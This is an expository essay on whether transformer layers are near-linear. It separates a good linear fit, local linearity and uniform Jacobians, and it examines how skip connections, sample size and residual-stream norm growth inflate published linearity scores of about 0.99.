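# Near-linearity of transformer layers and Jacobian tests of whether one transformation serves all inputs

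## What it would mean for a transformer layer to be linear

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers before predicting the next token. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that several research groups have examined layer by layer, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Every layer contains nonlinear operations, but a single matrix fitted to a layer's recorded inputs and outputs often predicts the outputs almost perfectly.

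There are two ways to read a close linear fit to a transformer layer. The layer may apply the same transformation to every input, or it may change its input so little that a matrix that little more than copies the input is bound to fit well. Telling these apart requires care with the word "linear", which researchers use for several properties of a layer that don't always occur together.

### The block and the residual stream

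A token's residual stream is the vector passed from one layer to the next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, preferred this name to the older "embedding", partly because it stresses that each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the token's original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added.

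A layer, or block, has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network (also called an MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. In a pre-normalised block, a normalisation step rescales the vector before each part. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, write such a block in two steps. With x for the residual stream before the block and y for the residual stream after it, these are:

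x′ = x + Attn(Norm(x))

y = x′ + MLP(Norm(x′))

The bare x in the first step is the skip connection, a path that copies the block's input unchanged into its output. Everything else goes into a single term:

y = x + u(x), where u(x) = Attn(Norm(x)) + MLP(Norm(x′))

The term u(x) is the block's update. It contains everything the block computes, because the skip connection only copies the input. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, call it the layer's marginal contribution and compare contributions across layers. In five of the seven model families they examined, neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's contributions. This pattern would be hard to see in y, which always includes the copied input. A statement can be true of y and false of u(x), so it helps to know which one the researchers measured when reading any result on linearity.

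Because of attention, a block's update to x depends on the other tokens in the text as well as on x, so the same vector can receive different updates in two different sentences. Strictly, then, an input to a block is a vector together with its context. To get one square matrix for a block, researchers hold the context fixed and vary a single token's vector. Skifstad and colleagues do this for the last token of the prompt. *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) defines a separate matrix for every pair of tokens, which describes how changing the first token's vector affects the second token's update. The matrix is zero if the first token comes later in the text than the second, because tokens in these models attend only to themselves and earlier tokens.

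### Where the nonlinearity enters

A map f is linear if f(ax + cz) = a f(x) + c f(z) for all vectors x and z and all numbers a and c. Doubling the input then doubles the output, and the output for a sum is the sum of the outputs. Every linear map between vectors is multiplication by a fixed matrix, f(x) = Ax. An affine map also adds a constant vector, f(x) = Ax + b. Much of the literature calls both "linear", and the difference matters little. Researchers who fit a matrix usually subtract the average from the data first, which removes b, and Elhage and colleagues point out that adding a coordinate that always equals one lets the weights absorb any constant.

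A transformer block is nonlinear in its normalisation, activation function and attention weights. Golden (2025) examines each in turn in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*.

Normalisation divides the vector x by a measure of its size, so doubling x leaves the output unchanged, whereas a linear map would double it. Elhage and colleagues note that normalisation is affine apart from this input-dependent scaling.

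The feed-forward network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, applies an activation function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The simplest activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Llama 3 models use a gated version, SwiGLU, which computes two lists of numbers from the input, applies a smooth nonlinear function to one of them, and multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Even without the smooth function, the product would not be linear, because both lists depend on the input.

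Attention gives each token a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens it attends to. With the weights fixed, this is matrix multiplication. But the weights come from a softmax, which exponentiates a set of scores and rescales the results to sum to one, and each score is a product of two token vectors.

In each of these departures from linearity, the block multiplies part of its input by a scale, gate value or attention weight that depends on the input. If we fix these coefficients at the values they take for a given text, the block is linear (up to constants). Whether one transformation serves all inputs therefore depends on how much the coefficients vary between inputs and how much that variation changes the update.

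### The Jacobian and the first-order expansion

Slopes are the natural tool for this question. For a function of one variable, the slope at a point is a single number. For a map between vectors, it is a matrix called the Jacobian, J(x). The entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ, the rate at which output coordinate i changes when only input coordinate j changes. For one token's vector in Llama 3.1 8B, the Jacobian of each block at each input has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or nearly 17 million slopes.

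With the Jacobian at x one can predict the response to a small change δ of the input. This is the first-order expansion:

f(x + δ) = f(x) + J(x)δ + r(δ)

The remainder r(δ) is the error in the straight-line prediction. In their error analysis, Skifstad and colleagues assume that its length is at most ½L‖δ‖² near the point of expansion, so halving δ cuts the bound to a quarter. The bound holds if L is the maximum rate at which the Jacobian changes with the input. For an affine map, J(x) is the matrix A everywhere, so L is zero and the remainder is zero for every δ.

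Since y = x + u(x), the block's Jacobian is the identity matrix I, which comes from the copied input x, plus the Jacobian of the update u(x). Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, treat the block's Jacobian as its local linear description and subtract I when studying the update alone.

### Three claims behind one word

With these definitions it is possible to separate three claims that discussions of "linear" transformers often run together.

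The weakest sense of linearity is that one matrix predicts the block's outputs from its inputs well over some dataset. The usual measure is a linearity score, the share of output variance that the best single linear map explains. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) reports scores around 0.99. A good fit describes output values at the recorded inputs and can be established without computing a slope.

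A layer is locally linear if its first-order expansion at each input x predicts how the output changes when x changes by a small amount δ. Every differentiable map meets this definition, because the error becomes negligible relative to δ as δ shrinks. A claim of local linearity is therefore informative only if it specifies how far the input can move before the prediction becomes inaccurate.

Uniformity is the claim that the Jacobian is the same matrix, or nearly the same, at different inputs. A block would need this property to apply one transformation to every input.

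The absolute value function, |x|, shows that a function can be locally linear without being uniform or well fit by a single line. Its slope is −1 for negative x and +1 for positive x. At x = 3 the expansion predicts |3 + δ| = 3 + δ, which is exact until the input reaches zero. The same is true at x = −3 with the opposite slope. So |x| is locally linear everywhere except at zero, where it has no slope. It is not uniform, because its slopes have opposite signs on the two sides of zero. A single line also fits it poorly. If the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the best line is flat, at height ½, and explains none of the variance.

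If all the inputs are positive, however, |x| is x, and all three claims hold exactly. Whether each claim holds therefore depends on the set of inputs. A block might be close to affine on encyclopaedia text but behave differently on computer code, and a test on encyclopaedia text alone could not reveal the difference.

### How the claims relate

Exact uniformity is the strongest of the three. Suppose a map f has the same Jacobian A at every point of a connected open domain, where a path joins any two points. Then f(x) − Ax has zero slope in every direction at every point, so it cannot change along any path and must equal some constant b. The map is therefore affine, with f(x) = Ax + b. The same matrix and constant fit any dataset drawn from the domain, and the first-order expansion is exact.

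A constant Jacobian guarantees a single affine map only if the domain is connected. A step function that is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x has zero slope everywhere except at x = 0, yet no single line fits both halves. Similarly, if a layer has the same Jacobian in two far-apart clusters of inputs, the constant b may still differ between them.

The Jacobians of a real block could at most be nearly constant, but this is enough to bound how far the block is from affine. If J(x) never differs from a fixed matrix A by more than ε over a convex domain (in the norm that measures how far a matrix can stretch a vector), then f(x) − f(z) differs from A(x − z) by at most ε times the distance between x and z. Nearly equal Jacobians therefore give a nearly affine map. Deciding what counts as near is difficult because each Jacobian of a block is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of the update.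 If the update Jacobians are small, the whole Jacobians will look alike even where the update Jacobians have nothing in common.

These implications do not hold in reverse. A ReLU network is the standard example, because it is locally linear without necessarily having a good overall fit or a uniform Jacobian. At a given input, each unit either passes its number on or outputs zero, and as long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed matrices and adds constants. With one hidden layer the Jacobian is J(x) = W₂D(x)W₁, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices and D(x) is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that records which units are on. All inputs with the same on-off pattern share one Jacobian and form a region, and the theory of piecewise-linear networks describes the whole network as a collection of such regions with one affine map in each. The first-order expansion is therefore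 exact around almost every input, except at the boundaries between regions. The absolute value is a network of this kind with two units, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Golden, discussing ReLU networks, observes that similar inputs may share a Jacobian but that one must usually compute it again at each input of interest. SwiGLU has no sharp switches, so the regions in a Llama block can only be approximate, meaning sets of inputs over which the Jacobian is nearly constant.

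A good linear fit does not guarantee uniformity either. For inputs between −1 and 1, a straight line explains more than 99.9 per cent of the variance in x + 0.01 sin(100x), because the ripple is only a hundredth high. Yet the slope swings between 0 and 2, and the first-order expansion is accurate only for steps well below 0.01. A good fit limits the size of the departures from a line but not their steepness. A good fit can also result from having too little data. If the inputs are vectors of 4,096 numbers and the dataset has at most 4,096 of them, all linearly independent, some matrix will reproduce any outputs exactly. A good fit is therefore evidence of linearity only on a larger dataset or on data held out from the fitting.

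In general, the fitted matrix is not even the average of the Jacobians. Consider |x| again, with three quarters of the inputs at 1 and one quarter at −3. The average slope is ¾ − ¼ = ½, but the line of best fit has slope −½ because the few inputs at −3 lie far from the rest and pull the line towards their large output. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports a milder version of this mismatch in transformer layers. It compares the best linear predictor of what a layer adds with the layer's average Jacobian, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for matrices that agree up to scale and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.44 on real residual-stream vectors and 0.98 on synthetic vectors with the same mean and covariance. The two matrices would be equal for Gaussian inputs, but real residual-stream vectors are not Gaussian.

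Published papers do not use separate terms for these properties. Skifstad and colleagues call transformer blocks "locally linear" and explain that, within a given layer, the Jacobians remain similar at the different vectors the model can reach, which is uniformity. Golden uses the same phrase to mean that freezing the scales, gate values and attention weights at one input gives a matrix that reproduces the model's output almost exactly at that input, but not at nearby inputs. For example, let f(x) = x · x, and freeze one of the two factors at x = 3. The frozen map multiplies by 3 and gives the right value, 9, but the slope of f at 3 is 6. At x = 3.1 the true value is 9.61, the first-order expansion gives 9.6, and the frozen map gives 9.3. Aubry and colleagues measure the "linearity" of a token's trajectory, by which they mean how straight a path its vector follows from layer to layer. A path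 can be straight even if every block along it is strongly nonlinear.

### Why the difference matters for interpretability

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network computes. If a block were uniform, its matrix would describe most of what the block does. Researchers could compute the matrix once, find which input directions it amplifies, suppresses or turns into others, and rely on the answer for any text. This would also save a lot of computation in practice. Skifstad and colleagues describe computing Jacobians in large models as slow and memory-intensive, but because Jacobians are similar across inputs, they can do the slow part in advance and reuse the result.

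A chain of affine maps is itself an affine map, so if all 32 blocks of Llama 3.1 8B were exactly affine, one matrix and one constant could replace them all, and depth would add nothing to what the model can compute. At least some of the blocks must therefore deviate from a single affine map in ways that affect what the model computes, however high their linearity scores.

If a block computes differently in different regions of its input space, one has to find the regions first and then study each, because a Jacobian from one region can mislead about another. For example, someone who measured the slope of |x| only at x = 3 would conclude that raising the input always raises the output, but raising a negative input towards zero lowers it.

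In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tried to trace how a language model arrives at its answers. They replaced the model's feed-forward networks with a more interpretable substitute and froze the attention weights and normalisation scales, which made the direct influence of one part on another linear. This let them graph the computation for a single prompt. They compare the frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate further away. Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph doesn't show why the model attended where it did. They also examined "global weights", the substitute model's connections that stay the same across prompts. These helped explain how the model adds small numbers, but without adjustment they were often harder to interpret than the single-prompt graphs.

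## Fitting one linear map between consecutive layers

The figure of 0.99 in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* is the best-known evidence that transformer layers are close to linear. The strength of this evidence depends on how Razzhigaev and colleagues calculated the figure and how many tokens they used in the fit.

### How to compute the score

Run a model on some text and record every token's residual stream before and after one layer. This gives two matrices, X and Y, each with n rows (one for each token) and d columns (one for each coordinate). The calculation then has four steps:

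1. Subtract each column's average, so that every coordinate has mean zero over the tokens.
2. Divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The squared entries of the resulting matrices, X̃ and Ỹ, each sum to one.
3. Find the d × d matrix A that brings X̃A as close as possible to Ỹ in total squared error. This is ordinary least squares, with one regression for each output coordinate and all the input coordinates as predictors.
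4. Subtract the remaining error from one:

linearity score = 1 − min ‖X̃A − Ỹ‖², taking the minimum over all matrices A

Because the squared entries of Ỹ sum to one, the error term is the share of the output variance that the best matrix leaves unexplained, and the score is an R² pooled over all coordinates. The score can't be negative, because setting A to zero gives an error of one. Dividing X by its norm doesn't change the score, because rescaling A compensates for it, but dividing Y by its norm makes scores comparable between layers whose vectors differ in length.

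The paper calls its result a Procrustes similarity, which is slightly misleading. *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* (2024) reviews the orthogonal Procrustes problem as one way to align two sets of vectors. That problem allows only orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the vectors and preserve all lengths and angles. Razzhigaev and colleagues allow any matrix, so A can also stretch some directions and delete others. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, and it triples the first and leaves the second unchanged. Its linearity score is 1, but the same formula restricted to orthogonal matrices gives 0.79. A layer can therefore have a high linearity score and still badly distort the geometry of its inputs.

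### The 2024 results

The models were all decoders, which generate text from left to right, and included members of the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families. Every layer had a linearity score close to 1. When the researchers subtracted each layer's input from its output and scored only the update, the scores fell significantly. They attributed the high scores partly to the updates being small, which makes most of a layer's output a copy of its input.

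They also tracked the score through training, using models with published intermediate checkpoints. The average score across layers fell during pretraining in every model they examined. This score was for the whole output, so the decline could mean that the updates became less linear, or only that the updates grew relative to the vectors they were added to.

For fine-tuning, the paper reports changes in the score of the update alone. Razzhigaev and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on three question-answering and inference tasks from the SuperGLUE benchmark (MultiRC, BoolQ and CB), treating each as a two-way classification. They also trained the models as reward models, which learn to score the better of two texts higher. The update's score rose in all 28 combinations of model and task, but by very different amounts:

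| Model | MultiRC | BoolQ | CB | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | +0.055 | +0.382 | +0.088 | +0.062 |
| Llama 2 7B | +0.141 | +0.051 | +0.081 | +0.194 |
| GPT-2 | +0.085 | +0.048 | +0.004 | +0.092 |

Some of these increases are small compared with the reported spread, such as Llama 2 7B's on CB (0.081 ± 0.070), but OPT-1.3B's on BoolQ (0.382 ± 0.004) is clearly not noise. The increases may occur because a model that only has to answer yes or no concentrates its updates in a few directions that a matrix can predict easily, but the paper doesn't test this.

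The paper's pretraining and fine-tuning results aren't directly comparable, because the pretraining curves describe the whole output and the fine-tuning table describes only the update. (The paper uses the term "main stream" for both.) Its conclusion nevertheless says that pretraining makes layers less linear and that fine-tuning "paradoxically" reverses this. The update's score might have risen during pretraining too, and without that measurement the paper can't show that fine-tuning reversed the trend.

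### The cosine regulariser

If small updates produce high scores, then pushing adjacent layers closer together should raise the score further. Razzhigaev and colleagues found the opposite. They pretrained small models of the Mistral design, with 150 million and 650 million parameters, on two small, clean datasets, and added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = λ Σ (1 − cos(hᵢ, hᵢ₋₁))

Here hᵢ is a token's vector after layer i, cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and λ is a weight set to 0.5. The penalty is zero if no layer changes the direction of any vector. With the penalty, the linearity score was lower at every layer.

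The average SuperGLUE score also rose, from 43.3 to 46.1 for the larger model and from 41.1 to 42.8 for the smaller one, and GPT-4 rated both models' stories higher. The paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated training runs for these comparisons, so chance may account for part of the gain.

Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that as the vectors at adjacent layers become more alike, training may compensate by strengthening the nonlinear processing in the updates. They present this as a hypothesis that needs more work, and the same result can arise in simpler ways.

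The penalty applies to the raw vectors, whereas the score first subtracts their mean. Suppose each token's vector is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and a token-specific vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Even if a layer replaced every token-specific vector with an unrelated one, the cosine between input and output would still be about 0.99. Centring removes the shared vector, and the score on what remains would be close to zero. Training could therefore reduce the penalty by enlarging the shared vector, which the score ignores.

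Cosines also don't depend on vector length. If a layer triples the vectors of half the tokens and leaves the other half unchanged, and the two halves are otherwise alike, every cosine is exactly 1 and the penalty is zero. But the best single matrix doubles every vector, which is wrong for every token, and the score is 0.8.

Finally, an update's score is the linear share of its variance, so it can fall without any increase in the nonlinear part. Suppose an update has a variance of 10, of which a matrix explains 9. If the penalty discourages large updates and training removes 8 units of the linear part, the score drops from 0.9 to 0.5 while the nonlinear part stays the same. This matters because the paper concludes that the regulariser reduced linearity measured without the residual component, which is the linearity of the update. The penalty limits how far an update can turn a vector but doesn't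 require the update to be a linear function of the input, so a lower score for the update is not especially surprising.

To support the compensation hypothesis, one would need to show that the unexplained part of the update grew in absolute terms. The paper's further evidence comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers, trained on the output of each layer of the 650-million-parameter model. The probes did better on a story-completion task when the model had been through regularised pretraining, so information about the task was evidently easier to read out. But the probes measured what the vectors contained, not how the layers had computed them, so these results don't show whether the unexplained part grew.

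### How many tokens the fit needs

With too few tokens, the score is 1 whatever the layer does. After centring, this happens with up to d + 1 tokens if their input vectors are affinely independent.

Larger datasets reduce this inflation gradually. Let R² be the share of variance that the best matrix would explain given unlimited data. If the errors behave like independent noise, the expected score on the fitted data is

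1 − (1 − R²)(1 − d/(n − 1))

For vectors of 4,096 numbers, this gives:

| Tokens | Score if true R² is 0 | Score if true R² is 0.5 | Score if true R² is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,563 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8,193 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.995 |
| 21,964 | 0.186 | 0.593 | 0.992 |
| 409,601 | 0.010 | 0.505 | 0.990 |

With enough tokens to get past the first row, a true score of 0.99 hardly changes. Mid-range scores, which one would expect for updates, change much more.

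Razzhigaev and colleagues don't state how many tokens they used or whether they tested the matrix on tokens outside the fit. If they had used no more tokens than dimensions, the update would have scored 1 as well. For the models where it scored clearly lower, the fit must therefore have used more tokens than dimensions. How many more is unknown, so the published update scores could be too high by anything from a negligible amount to a large one.

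The first and third rows of the table come from a real replication. *MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) applied the score to LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion, two models that turn images into vectors and feed them to a language model along with the text. It reported almost perfect linearity for both the 1,563 text tokens and the 21,964 image tokens, which came from 16 questions in a school science dataset.

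This result was inevitable for the text tokens, except at the first layer, where repeated words can enter as identical vectors and leave as different ones. The paper describes one model's text curve as smooth and the other's as jagged, but an exact fit would have put both curves at 1, so the jaggedness probably comes from numerical error or a departure from the published formula.

The image result is more informative, since unrelated outputs would have scored only about 0.19. However, all the image tokens come from 16 questions, and tokens from the same picture resemble one another, so the effective sample is smaller than the token count. LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens became slightly less linear with depth, while OmniFusion's did not. The paper suggests that OmniFusion processes its images more before the language model receives them, which leaves less for the layers to do, but this is a guess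 based on two models and one dataset. Both models also process images inside a language decoder, so the result may not apply to transformers built for vision alone.

Mussabayev and Mussabayev report a second score meant to exclude the copied input. As printed, their formula subtracts X̃ from Ỹ but doesn't rescale the difference to unit norm. Without rescaling, the subtraction changes the best matrix from A to A − I but leaves the error unchanged, so the second score equals the first. This may be why they concluded that the blocks contribute surprisingly little to the residual stream, far less than in text-only models.

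### Held-out fits and encoders

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) fitted matrices between layers and tested them on new data in *Jump to Conclusions*, a year before the 0.99 result. They took one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences for fitting and from another 3,000 for testing. Their GPT-2 model has vectors of 1,600 numbers and their BERT model vectors of 1,024, so both fits had several times more tokens than dimensions. Taking one token per sentence also kept the samples fairly independent.

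Yom Din and colleagues compared each fitted matrix with copying the earlier vector. The matrix predicted the later vector better in both models, whether the layers were neighbours or far apart. In BERT, copying failed completely between most layers, and they concluded that every block changes the vectors substantially. Part of that change may be simple rescaling, because BERT normalises each vector after adding the update, so its skip connection doesn't pass the vector on unchanged.

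BERT is an encoder, a transformer in which each token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. This matters because the abstract of *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* describes near-linearity as "exclusive to transformer decoders". The paper's experiments covered only decoders, so they can't establish that encoders lack the property, and its limitations section says that the findings may not generalise to encoders.

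In an earlier study, *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021) found strong nonlinearity, but they scored the attention and feed-forward parts separately, without their skip connections. Their score is the average cosine between a part's true output and a linear prediction of it. Vectors that point in roughly the same direction are easy to predict by this measure, so they subtracted the average cosine between random pairs of tokens and rescaled the result so that a perfect prediction still scored 1. Apart from attention in the first layer, both parts were most linear near the model's input and output and least linear in the middle.

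These scores may be too low because Zhao and colleagues may have stopped training their linear approximation too early. They trained it by gradient descent for roughly 1,800 steps (three passes over about 39,000 examples in batches of 64). *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) reports that a linear layer trained this way on feed-forward activations needed about 50,000 steps to converge and could look much worse than the exact least-squares solution before then. The models and data differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. Razzhigaev and colleagues compute their score by least squares, which avoids the problem.

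More recent results for decoders are less uniform than those of 2024. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports an R² of about 0.95 for the blocks of GPT-2, but for Mistral 7B the values range from 0.17 in the first block to 0.93 in the last. An R² of 0.17 is hard to reconcile with near-perfect linearity unless the regression predicts the block's update rather than its whole output. Papers can evidently differ this much on "block linearity", so a reported value is hard to interpret without knowing exactly what the regression predicts.

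### Directions and tokens that hardly count

Even when measured accurately on plenty of held-out data, the score is based on average squared error, so it depends mostly on the directions in which the vectors vary most. These may not be the directions that matter for the model's predictions. In one experiment in *Variance Is Not Importance*, eight of 768 directions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance. A matrix that predicted those eight perfectly and the other 760 not at all would score 0.95. But keeping only those eight directions raised the model's perplexity from 47 to 3,441, which means it could no longer predict text usefully.

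Variance is also more concentrated in some layers than in others. One measure of this is anisotropy, which Mussabayev and Mussabayev define as the share of variance along the single most variable direction. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, found that anisotropy in decoders peaks in the middle layers. A middle layer could therefore score higher than an early one just because its score depends on fewer directions. Yom Din and colleagues reduced this problem by computing a separate R² for each coordinate and averaging them, which gives low-variance coordinates as much weight as high-variance ones.

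Averaging over tokens hides errors in a similar way. If a matrix failed completely on one token in a hundred and was perfect on the rest, the score would still be 0.99, provided that the failed tokens had typical variance. The appendix to *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* suggests that something like this happens in some layers of OPT-1.3B, where the distribution of errors has a long tail because the matrix predicts most tokens well and a few very badly. Razzhigaev and colleagues propose that rare features on a few tokens trigger strongly nonlinear processing, and that these tokens greatly influence the model's behaviour.

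The tail is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The errors are absolute distances, so a token with a very long vector can have a large error even if the matrix is only off by a few per cent. Dividing each error by the length of the token's vector or update would distinguish these tokens from ones the matrix fits badly. The error distribution also doesn't show whether the errors affect the model's behaviour. Testing that would require replacing the layer's output with the matrix's output on the tail tokens alone and checking whether the model's predictions get worse.

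In the follow-up *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) examined which tokens have large linear errors. They trained a copy of each model to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's vectors, and used its success to measure how much context the token carries. Punctuation and words such as "the" carried the most context and nouns the least. Tokens that carried more context tended to have smaller linear errors. Over 13 models, this correlation ranged from 0.56 in Gemma 2 9B down to 0.05 in Llama 3 8B. *LLM-Microscope* calls the correlation strong, but even the highest value accounts for less than a third of the variation between tokens.

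Particular words also don't seem to need nonlinear processing everywhere they occur. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) identified 221 tokens in Wikipedia text for which the nonlinear feed-forward network in layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium seemed necessary. Of the 149 that also appeared in other Wikipedia articles, only 47 still met the criterion, and for 40 the network made predictions worse. The correlation between a token's values in the two samples was 0.04, or −0.06 when the second sample came from LAMBADA, a different corpus.

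Some instability was to be expected, because the list included tokens seen as few as ten times, and extreme averages from small samples tend to be less extreme when measured again. But if the need for nonlinearity depended on the word itself, some correlation should have remained. Large errors might instead depend on the word's context, in which case a list of difficult words would not help find the inputs on which a layer departs from its fitted matrix.

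## How the skip connection raises the linearity score

When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted each layer's input from its output, scores close to 1 fell significantly. An exact formula relates the scores before and after the subtraction, so we can calculate how much of a score of 0.99 comes from the skip connection alone.

### The score as a function of the update

Let X and Y again be the centred residual streams before and after a block, and let U = Y − X be the updates. For any matrix A,

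XA − Y = X(A − I) − U

The error that A makes in predicting the output is therefore the same as the error that A − I makes in predicting the update. It follows that the best matrix for the output is the identity plus the best matrix for the update, and that both fits leave the same squared error, (1 − R²(U))‖U‖², where R²(U) is the update R². The linearity score divides this error by the output's squared norm:

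linearity score = 1 − (1 − R²(U)) · ‖U‖² / ‖Y‖²

Suppose the update has a tenth of the output's norm and no linear structure at all. The score is 1 − 1 × 0.01 = 0.99. If the update has a fifth of the output's norm and a matrix explains half of its variance, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.98. The values in this table are arithmetic from the formula, not measurements:

| Update norm ÷ output norm | Score if update R² is 0 | Score if update R² is 0.5 | Score if update R² is 0.9 |
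|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 0.960 | 0.980 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.975 |

Reversing the calculation gives the update R² for a given score and norm ratio. A score of 0.99 implies an update R² of 0 if the norm ratio is 0.1, 0.75 if it is 0.2, and 0.96 if it is 0.5. Without the norm ratio, readers can infer almost nothing about the update from a published score of 0.99.

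The abstract of *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* attributes the drop in linearity to the layers' "consistently low output norm". By the formula, the drop equals (1 − R²(U))(1 − ‖U‖²/‖Y‖²). Small updates make it larger, but perfectly linear updates would produce no drop, however small they were. A large drop therefore means that a single matrix fails to fit a substantial part of the update.

### Why the updates are small

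Razzhigaev and colleagues plotted the norm of each block's output against the norm of the resulting residual stream and described the blocks' contributions as "remarkably low". They also found that the vectors at adjacent layers point in nearly the same direction. Both observations are expected in a pre-normalised model, because the stream accumulates updates while normalisation fixes the scale of each block's input.

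*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives how layer updates accumulate in the residual stream. If each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared length of the sum after L layers is L. The stream's norm therefore grows as the square root of depth, while each new update still has length 1. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives the same pattern for a full pre-normalised transformer, where the stream's variance grows linearly with the number of layers and the variance of a block's output stays constant.

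This simple model produces high linearity scores even though no matrix could predict any layer's update. If the embedding counts as one more vector of length 1, the squared norm after layer l is l + 1. The latest update contributes 1 of that, so layer l scores l/(l + 1). The score is 0.5 at layer 1, 0.9 at layer 9 and 0.97 at layer 32, and the average over 32 layers is 0.90.

In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) point out that a block's output tends to correlate with its input, especially early in training, and that the stream's norm can then grow roughly in proportion to depth. The norm ratio would fall to 0.1 by layer 9 if every update pointed in the same direction as the stream, but not until layer 99 if the updates were independent of it.

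Figliolia and Millidge give two reasons why it is difficult for later blocks to produce updates large enough to match the growing stream. First, a block's input has a fixed scale, so the block needs larger weights to produce a larger output, and weight decay, a standard training penalty, discourages large weights. Second, normalisation removes the length of each token's vector, so a block can match the stream's norm only on average. Its update will be relatively small for tokens with long vectors and relatively large for tokens with short ones.

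Measurements on trained models mostly agree with this account. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared the norm of each layer's update with that of the stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school mathematics problems. The stream grew rapidly and the updates more slowly. The ratio of update to stream stayed fairly constant through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers, whereas the simple model predicts a steady decline. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that in models of 16 and 32 layers the variance of the stream accumulated with depth, while that of the attention and feed-forward outputs grew only moderately. The updates can grow somewhat despite weight decay because normalisation has its own learned scaling factor, which *Learning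 in Compact Spaces* identifies as the likely source of the growth.

Csordás and colleagues measured the lengths of the raw vectors, whereas the score's formula uses the norms of centred data. Centring removes any vector shared by all tokens, so a raw ratio of 0.1 can correspond to a much larger centred ratio. Calculating how much a score depends on the skip connection requires the norms of the centred matrices used in the fit.

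### Deep blocks and the identity

The same growth also moves a block's derivative towards the identity. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Song and colleagues write the update Jacobian of each part of a pre-normalised block as a product that includes the derivative of the normalisation. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that this derivative contains a factor of about one over the root mean square of the stream's entries. A larger stream therefore makes the update less sensitive to any given change in its input.

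How quickly this happens depends on how fast the stream grows. *The Curse of Depth* describes the growth in variance as exponential in its abstract, but its lemma, which assumes independent, normally distributed vectors and weights, only bounds the growth between linear and exponential. In the lemma, each layer multiplies the variance by about 1 + 1/σ, where σ is the stream's standard deviation. This factor approaches 1 as σ rises, and the variance grows roughly as the square of the depth. Sustained exponential growth would be hard to reconcile with near-identity layers. For example, if uncorrelated updates doubled the variance at every layer, each update would supply half the variance of its block's output at any depth.

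Sun and colleagues also measured the angle between a token's vectors at different layers, on a scale where 1 is 180 degrees. In DeepSeek-7B the angle fell below 0.2 after the 18th layer, and in Qwen3-8B nearly half the layers were within 0.2 of the layer before. In Llama 2 13B the angle approached zero over the last third of the network.

A distance of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 36 degrees. To turn a vector that far, a block must add an update with at least 59 per cent of the output's norm. The norm ratio can be as low as 0.1 only if the distance is at most about 0.03. The Llama 2 result suggests that the blocks nearly copy their input, but a distance just under 0.2 would be compatible with large updates.

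Their most direct evidence is a set of Jacobian heatmaps for Llama 2 7B, in which the diagonal increasingly dominates with depth. But each heatmap is an average over tokens, so slopes that are positive for some tokens and negative for others cancel. Fernando and Guitchounts computed Jacobians for individual inputs in Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the ratio of the update Jacobian's norm to the whole Jacobian's norm fell with depth, but only to 0.518.

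Researchers also disagree about whether norm growth is why deep layers are less useful. Sun and colleagues propose dividing the normalised input of layer l by the square root of l and report better training results. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that this scaling did not improve the use of later layers on any of three diagnostics. The relative size of an update is thus an uncertain guide to how much a layer contributes.

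### What a nearly copied input has in common with others

One can argue that the linearity score is still correct. The identity is a linear map and is the same for every input, so if a block's output is its input plus a small correction, a single transformation accounts for most of the output.

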